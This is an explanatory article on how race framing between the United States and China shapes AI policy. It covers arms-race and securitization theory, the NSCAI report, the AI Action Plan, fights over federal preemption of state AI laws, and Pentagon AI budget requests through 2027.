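# AI rivalry between the United States, Israel and their adversaries, and how national security framing shapes AI development

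## What an arms race is and what it means to treat AI as a security matter

Race framing means describing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between states that one of them will win. Officials and company executives in the United States and Israel often speak this way, usually with China or Iran as the rival, and use the framing to defend decisions about public money, computer chips, weapons and safety rules. A typical example is the first sentence of the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's AI policy programme: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence."

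That sentence implies that the competitors are countries, rather than companies or laboratories, and that the race has an end, so somebody can win it. According to the lines that follow, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from researchers at a Washington think tank, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and collect economic and military benefits. The space race is their precedent. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon and that AI has no such endpoint. The word "race" is also vague, since it covers several kinds of rivalry for which scholars have narrower terms.

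### Arms races and other contests

In international relations, an arms race is a military build-up by two or more states in response to one another. In an account published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), one state fears another and adds to its weapons. The rival sees this and adds to its own. The first state now has more to fear than when it began, so it arms again.

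Lewis Fry Richardson gave the idea a mathematical form in a model published in 1960. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* gives a version in which each side's increase depends on its rival's increase in the previous period. If each side responds to every increase with one half as large, an opening increase of 10 units leads to one of 5, then 2.5, and the increases shrink toward zero. If each side responds with one and a half times as much, the same 10 units lead to 15, then 22.5, and the increases keep growing. In general, if one state multiplies its rival's last increase by *a* and the other by *b*, the increases grow when *ab* is greater than 1 and shrink when it is less than 1.

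According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, scholars have never settled on a definition of an arms race because it is hard to tell one from the ordinary replacement of old equipment. Michael Wallace proposed a test in 1979, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI. The test requires two or more states to be roughly comparable in strength and to have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must also grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. By Wallace's figures, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race growth exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

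Scharre concluded that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and entanglement, but that military AI does not meet the condition about spending. The estimate he used put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still put AI at roughly 1 per cent. Both figures are shares of a budget, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth. They support Scharre's conclusion indirectly, because an item this small cannot raise total military spending by a tenth in a year. That argument would no longer hold if AI's share became large, which the definition does not rule out.

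A technology race is a contest to develop a new technology ahead of rivals, whether or not anyone makes weapons from it. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars often prefer this term to "arms race" for AI because it is broader. The stakes can still be very high. Scharre gives the example of industrialisation, when military power followed economic power. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia.

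In economic competition, firms compete for profit, and the best measures of success are revenue and market share, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out. Diplomats and generals need not be involved. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) offers an explanation of why people confuse this with a contest between states. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and their competition is close to zero-sum, since one company's gain in market share is another's loss. Observers then assume that the companies' governments are in the same kind of fight.

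In a contest over adoption, several parties already have a technology and compete to make the best use of it. Scharre now describes military AI competition between the United States and China as this kind of contest, in which the side whose organisations can absorb the technology will do better. According to the White House plan, slow adoption, more than any shortage of models or tools, is the bottleneck in the American economy. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon declared that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and called for measuring adoption rates and the time each development cycle takes. A department's main obstacle in this kind of race can be its own procurement rules.

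### Why AI as a whole does not fit, and military AI might

Most scholars who have addressed the question deny that AI as a whole is an arms race. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports broad agreement on this point, but cites only a few sources for this claim. The agreement is still significant because these writers already think AI is worth comparing to nuclear weapons.

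Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and nobody would call the spread of electric lighting an arms race. AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. The same software that finds a tumour in a scan can, with other training data, find a tank in a satellite photograph. This makes military AI harder for inspectors to count than missiles. An investment in AI may end up in a hospital, a missile battery or both, and a rival abroad may not be able to tell which.

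Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that states are not all running a single race, but that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, the most computing power and the most talent will help decide which of them leads the world. This claim concerns how much a lead is worth, not how the two states spend on weapons, so one can accept it and still deny that there is an arms race.

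Hatz finds that some scholars accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military AI. Scharre rejects the label on the basis of spending, but he sees something like an arms race in speed, in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving to outrun one another. Machines react faster than people, so if one army lets software make more of its decisions, its opponent may feel obliged to do the same, even if the software decides badly. Both could end up with less control over their own forces and no advantage over each other.

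### The security dilemma

The pressure on those two armies is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. A state that makes itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe, whatever it intends. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. When Germany built its own fleet, the British saw it as a threat.

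Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked through the possibilities:

- If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage.
- If Russia built one and Britain did not, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage.
- If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off.

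He recommended building the British railway, which he treated as "defensive" and the Russian one as "offensive", though both would carry troops to the same place. Jervis observes that the memorandum leaves out the case in which neither country builds, which would have spared both the expense.

Whether two states can both hold back from arming depends partly on what each wants most. In the Stag Hunt, a game theory model, both sides prefer mutual restraint and arm only because they fear the other will, so reassurance may be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other holds back, and if they play only once, the rational choice is to arm. Restraint becomes more likely if they deal with each other repeatedly. For Jervis, the strongest force behind the security dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side arms. His example is the American argument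 over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser distinguishes arms build-ups that a state's situation requires from those that are poorly matched to it. A state facing a real danger may do best to arm even if its rival arms too, but a state that buys weapons because it misjudges its situation ends up less secure.

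Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race" does, because a security dilemma doesn't require a surge in spending. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can help create the dilemma, since each country's hurried investment looks to the other like evidence of hostile plans.

### Securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They treated saying the word "security" as an act that changes something, like making a promise or naming a ship. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that an official who uses the word about some development thereby "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it."

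*Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, became the standard account of securitization. It divides the process into four parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with quotations from the book. A speaker, usually someone with authority, such as a minister, claims that something is under threat. The threatened thing, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an industry, a form of government or a national identity. An audience, either the public or other members of the elite, must accept the claim, and until it does, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The fourth part is an exceptional measure, one that ordinary rules and procedures would not allow.

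In an invented example, the energy minister of Norland tells parliament that neighbouring Sudria is training an AI system able to black out Norland's electricity grid, and that Norland must have a better system first. She asks for a law that lets a private company build a large computing site beside a reservoir without the usual environmental review. The minister is the speaker, the electricity supply is the thing under threat, parliament is the audience, and the skipped review is the exceptional measure. Her move succeeds only if parliament votes yes, in which case Norland has securitized AI, at least for this purpose. If she had asked for the same site through the normal budget, with the review, that would have been ordinary politics, even if she had often mentioned Sudria.

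None of this depends on whether Sudria has such a system. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that an issue is securitized when people have been persuaded by its portrayal as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. Parliament might have been right to vote yes. Some critics of the Copenhagen School say it takes national security too lightly, and others think some dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment but do not get it.

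Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish two ways of making AI a security matter. A threat-based account identifies an adversary and justifies secrecy or unconstrained action. A risk-based account concerns harms that might arise later, often with no enemy behind them, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. A government worried about accidents has a reason to test a system for longer, but one worried about a rival such as Sudria has a reason to finish it sooner. Race framing is threat-based because a race needs an opponent.

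### What governments are trying to control

AI depends on a chain of resources that Späth and others call the AI stack, including chips, energy, data and skilled people. The chips are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Data centres house thousands of them, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Developers use this equipment to train a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights.

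A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can stop being one within months. Hatz's definition adds that such models could have dangerous capabilities. Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these open-weight models. The difference matters a great deal to a government that wants to keep AI from a rival, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips and a company can close a foreign customer's account, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

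### Four questions for each case

The Copenhagen scheme has no separate place for the company that got its site by the reservoir, or for the people who drink the water. Four questions take in more of what happens when a government defends a decision by pointing to a race:

- **Whom does the speaker name as the rival?** It may be one state, a group of states or an unnamed "adversary", and the name may change while the policy stays the same.
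- **What does the government decide?** A speech about a race can lead to a budget, a ban, a weapon, a waiver or nothing.
- **Who gains?** The beneficiaries may include the country as a whole, but also a ministry, an army or a supplier.
- **What does the country give up?** In Norland it was an environmental review. It can also be money, foreign customers, a safety test or a legal protection, and the people who bear the loss may live in another country.

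## The race with China as an argument in American politics

American politicians and executives began to talk of an AI race with China in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, says that technology and defence circles in Washington noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

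Most later versions of the argument have the same four steps: China intends to overtake the United States in AI; the country that leads will gain wealth and military power; some American policy, or the lack of one, is slowing the United States down; and therefore the policy should change. The first two steps vary little between speakers. The third can involve nearly any policy, so people have used the argument to support research budgets, export bans, export deals and looser copyright law.

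Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used competition with China as an argument against strict privacy law when he testified to the Senate in 2018. The senators had called him in after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that worked under different rules.

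### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the fullest official statement of the argument in March 2021. Congress had created the commission through the 2019 defence authorisation act to advise lawmakers and the president, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) lists several of the commission's 15 members, including its chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as well as Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon.

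After two years' work, NSCAI's commissioners produced a report of about 750 pages. In the *Final Report Executive Summary*, they warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They thought China could become the world leader in AI within a decade, and already considered it a peer in many areas and ahead in some applications. "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China," Schmidt and his vice chair wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. They also described it as a competition of values, and called China's use of AI on its own citizens a chilling precedent.

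The extracts in *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021) include a request for $40 billion for federal AI research, which the commissioners called "a modest down payment". They also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers, and they wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Three of the commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell computing services to government and stood to gain from the commission's advice.

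The report was milder than its reputation on international cooperation. The commissioners thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", and Xu Klein quoted this passage near the top of a news story for the *South China Morning Post*. They also wanted countries to race together on problems such as vaccines. Later advocates of the race have quoted these parts less often.

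The national press paid little attention to the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a critical account from 2021, senior officials of both parties already believed in a long struggle with China for supremacy, and the report strengthened that belief. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the commission's audience had mostly accepted the claim already. Some of the commission's staff moved into government. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, credits several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the NSCAI, with laying the groundwork for the chip controls of October 2022.

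### The belief in a finish line

The commission had warned of a gradual loss of leadership. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people in and around the Biden administration came to fear something more abrupt. They were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Transformer identifies three ideas that became popular among them:

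- **Short timelines:** AGI would arrive within years.
- **Fast takeoff:** it would arrive suddenly, rather than through many small improvements.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** the first state to have it would gain a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

The third idea depends on the second. If AGI came gradually, a rival a few months behind would soon have something nearly as good, and the leader would have little time to turn a better model into lasting power. If AGI came suddenly, a few months might be enough. This version of the race therefore has an endpoint, which Arbel and Tokson think AI lacks.

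In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries, an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. The allies would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* the same year that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants.

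By January 2025, reporters who interviewed Biden's senior officials found that every background conversation "came back to China". Transformer attributes this partly to a network of researchers and donors, including Open Philanthropy. That foundation funded RAND and CSET, a think tank from which several officials came. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

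### Two meanings of winning

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed how close the race was and that Biden's order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Three days later Trump signed a new order whose stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That order led to the AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments before publishing the plan, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*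 (2025).

Biden's officials and Trump's used such similar language that the change in policy is easy to miss. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that a single invention, such as AGI, would decide the race. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". On that view, a state wins by market share instead. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the whole set of chips, models, software and standards.

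Amodei sees the sale of a large order of advanced American chips to a Chinese AI developer as a serious loss because it brings China closer to powerful AI. Sacks thinks such a sale can benefit the United States, since the developer stays dependent on American hardware and a Chinese chipmaker loses a customer whose money would have funded its next design. Nvidia, which makes such chips, agrees with Sacks and says America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

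The plan proposes exporting the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and it also describes denying adversaries access to advanced computing as a matter of national security. These goals are compatible as long as the United States can sort its customers into allies and adversaries and keep chips from moving between them, but they conflict when the customer is China. Geoff Gertz, one of the researchers who annotated the plan for CNAS, observed that allied governments were unsure what the American strategy was after the administration reversed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

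The countries that are supposed to buy the American AI stack also see the export plan differently. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes the plan for treating the rest of the world as a market that either America or China will supply with the full stack. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, since those allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

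An official can defend either banning a sale or allowing it as a way to win the race, so the goal of winning does little to determine policy until someone defines what winning means.

### China as a reason not to regulate

Race framing has been more consistent in domestic politics, where nearly everyone who uses it wants fewer rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first American proposal to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not base this objection on China, so the veto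 is weak evidence that the campaign's main slogan worked.

In March 2025 companies sent the White House their suggestions for the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in connection with every proposal. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Looser copyright restrictions would have moved money or bargaining power from authors and publishers to AI developers. The reference to China invites officials to treat the fairness of that transfer, an ordinary question about property, as a matter of national survival.

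In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China, but Congress then removed it from the bill. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In this case, however, the supporters made a securitizing move and the audience whose votes they needed rejected it.

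The administration went on without Congress. In the Action Plan, it proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans looked for another bill to carry the moratorium that autumn. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Jung (2026) treats this demand as the prelude to what followed in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

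The order begins with the race. The United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Trump then gave his officials a series of instructions:

- The attorney general must form a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must list "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose part of their money from a federal broadband programme.
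- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure rule for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a federal law to override conflicting state ones. It may not touch state laws on child safety, most rules about data centres, or a state's own purchases of AI.

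The order does not name China or any other adversary. The race explains the order's urgency but little else in it, because its specific complaints are mostly domestic. Trump objected that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. A person could hold these objections even if China did not exist, and someone who greatly fears China could still reject all three.

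### Where federal preemption stands in December 2026

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes the year's attempts at preemption, most of which came from the executive branch. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law.

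No court has settled the matter. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. The new law is weaker and relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The plaintiffs apparently got the result they wanted, though legislators may have had reasons other than the lawsuits for changing the law.

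The terms of the debate in Congress shifted during 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Trump administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but changed their tone after the announcement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June that paired new federal rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Bullock considered the bill the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

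The two introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In return, federal officials could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does.

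The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who speak up. At a debate on 1 December, he said of the proposed ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### "Mutually assured deregulation" and the cost of rules

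Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written the most direct attack on the case for deregulation. He asks whether removing safety rules would make a country safer even if the arms race is real. He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this view rests on three false assumptions.

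"Mutually Assured Deregulation", a paper by Gilad Abiri, disputes three assumptions behind the case for loosening AI rules to stay ahead of China. The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow innovation substantially. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and gives the example of the car industry, where environmental standards helped to create Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD. The third is that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance. Abiri thinks the dangers grow with time, from cyberattacks and mass disinformation to help with biological weapons and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Each country that drops its rules to keep up gives the others a reason to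 do the same, which exposes them all to the same accidents and misuse. The title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed.

Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening sentence about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's impression, but it is a small piece of evidence that the effect is mutual, with American talk of dominance weakening the case for guardrails in China.

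Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap can also be used to argue against him. If a lead disappears within months, a government gains little by giving up permanent safeguards to extend it. But a defender of racing could reply that, with the rival so close, even a short delay could let it take the lead. Which reading is right depends on whether being first for a few months matters, which in turn depends on whether AGI will arrive suddenly, as the Biden officials believed.

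Abiri also argues against an extreme view, since few people would say that a month of speed outweighs *any* reduction in risk. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which supports the administration, objects specifically to what Biden's approach would have done, calling it fear-based and over-regulatory. Someone who thinks a given rule does more harm than good can accept much of what Abiri writes.

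Some rules do slow companies down. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the December debate that some online safety laws require a company to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. He added that inconsistent state laws burden small firms most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states. This is a lobbyist's assertion, not a measurement, but the argument is reasonable, because reading and comparing fifty statutes takes about as many lawyers' hours for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Required safety tests also take time. The evidence that regulation barely affects competitiveness comes largely from environmental law, which may be a poor guide to software that companies update every few weeks.

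Schruers's complaint, though, supports having one set of rules, whether strict or lenient. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, drew that conclusion at the same event. He wants Congress to match the strongest protections that states have passed. That would remove much of the patchwork, but it is clearly not what Trump meant by "minimally burdensome". If the industry objected only to the patchwork, Butler's proposal should satisfy it about as well as Trump's.

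### Measuring the language

Two studies have tried to measure how governments talk about AI and security. For the first, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They used software to mark passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

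In the collection, "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Risk" and "regulation" appeared in the same passage 66 times, or about once for every 17 uses of "risk". Passages that mentioned an adversary almost never mentioned regulation. The two words appeared together once, while "adversary" and "militarization" appeared together 18 times.

Individual documents also differed sharply. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of all codes and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In an NSCAI report that the researchers date to 2019, two years before the final one, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 per cent, and the text referred to China 696 times. The researchers suggest that the difference reflects the kind of institution that wrote each document, since a national security commission will naturally discuss threats. They also considered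 whether the difference depends on the president. Most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but there were too few texts for a firm conclusion, and one of Trump's orders from 2020 leaned towards the language of risk.

Outside government, most of the technical organisations presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole and named no enemy state. Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, were exceptions that presented China as the enemy.

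Because the collection is small and the researchers chose its contents, the percentages describe those 25 texts, not American politics in general. The collection also predates the Action Plan. The order of December 2025 would be an interesting addition because Trump discussed adversaries and regulation in consecutive paragraphs and presented regulation as helping the adversary.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China published between 2023 and 2025. They built a network for each of the three, linking words that tend to occur within 15 words of each other. Each link has a strength score, which is 0 when the two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 when they never appear apart.

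| | Most connected term | Closest neighbour of "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | risk | robustness | 0.38 |
| European Union | high risk | health | 0.52 |
| China | *anquan* (safety or security) | stability | 0.24 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by "safety." For American officials a safe system is one that works reliably, for European ones it is a product that does not harm health or rights, and for Chinese ones it is a service that does not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang argue that this difference, more than rivalry, explains why the three find it hard to coordinate, and that the idea of competition over a single asset is therefore mistaken. That argument goes further than their data, since two governments can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips and engineers. The American texts also include Biden's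 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked, so some of the vocabulary in the table belongs to a policy that no longer exists.

Neither study shows whether race language persuades anyone. Both analysed what officials and experts wrote, and Guo and Zhang measured words about safety, not racing. Evidence of persuasion has to come from how audiences respond, such as how Congress treated the moratorium.

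### Profit and truth

There is strong evidence that some people have profited from the race argument. Palantir and Scale AI, which pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Shortly after Aschenbrenner published his essay, he started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in the energy, chip and data centre businesses he had argued the country needs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to oppose, among other things, policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

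People who profit from the argument about a race with China may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to check their claims against other sources. The same applies to critics, whose funders also have interests.

Companies' self-interest is also a poor guide to which version of the argument to reject, because different companies benefit from opposite versions. Nvidia earns money if the United States tries to win by selling chips to China, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, benefits if the United States tries to win by withholding them.

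According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion concerns Altman's motive and does not show whether China had such a project. Transformer's best evidence on that question is that China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as such a project would require.

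## Public spending and private investment justified by rivalry

Until 2025 the American government published only small budgets for AI, even while its officials warned about China. The Trump administration has since asked for far more, mostly for drones and military computing, but Congress had not approved most of it by late November 2026. Private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. They often mention China when they want something from the government, but they have commercial reasons for most of that spending.

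### The Pentagon's AI budget

The Pentagon asked Congress for $874 million for AI for fiscal year 2022 and $1.8 billion for 2024. *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'* (Elkind, 2023) quoted an expert who thought the money would help the country keep pace with China in "the arms race of our generation". The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion again for 2025, but officials could not immediately list everything that sum covered when DefenseScoop (2024) asked. The comptroller, Mike McCord, said AI was part of "so many things" that a breakdown was hard to produce (C4ISRNET, 2024).

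The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomous systems their own section, according to a defence official in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, and it sought $13.4 billion for them. Most of this was for vehicles. CDO Magazine (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones and only $200 million for AI and automation technologies. Sherman (2025) notes in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the total also includes remotely operated systems, so a drone that a person steers from the ground can count. The sevenfold rise from 2025 to 2026 therefore comes largely from a change in what was counted.

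| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers | Share of defence request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI research and development | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI programmes, with no full list | 0.2% |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles | 1.3% |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics and AI | 7.1% |

The 2027 figure comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), "Department of War" being the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It has four parts:

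- **Drones, $53.6 billion.** This includes $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and container platforms.
- **"Sovereign AI infrastructure", $46 billion.** The Pentagon wants its own large computing centres in place of the scattered clusters of chips it buys now.
- **"AI-enabled deterrence", $2.4 billion.** The details are secret.
- **"Pace setting projects", $500 million.** These belong to the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and are supposed to help it "stay ahead of our adversaries".

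Without the drones, the request for AI is $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent of the whole.

The drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Working Group (DAWG), which took over a Biden-era programme called Replicator. The Pentagon presented Replicator in 2023 as a way to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones, but by 2025 it was "limping along", according to Defense One (2026). DAWG received $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of this is in the ordinary budget.

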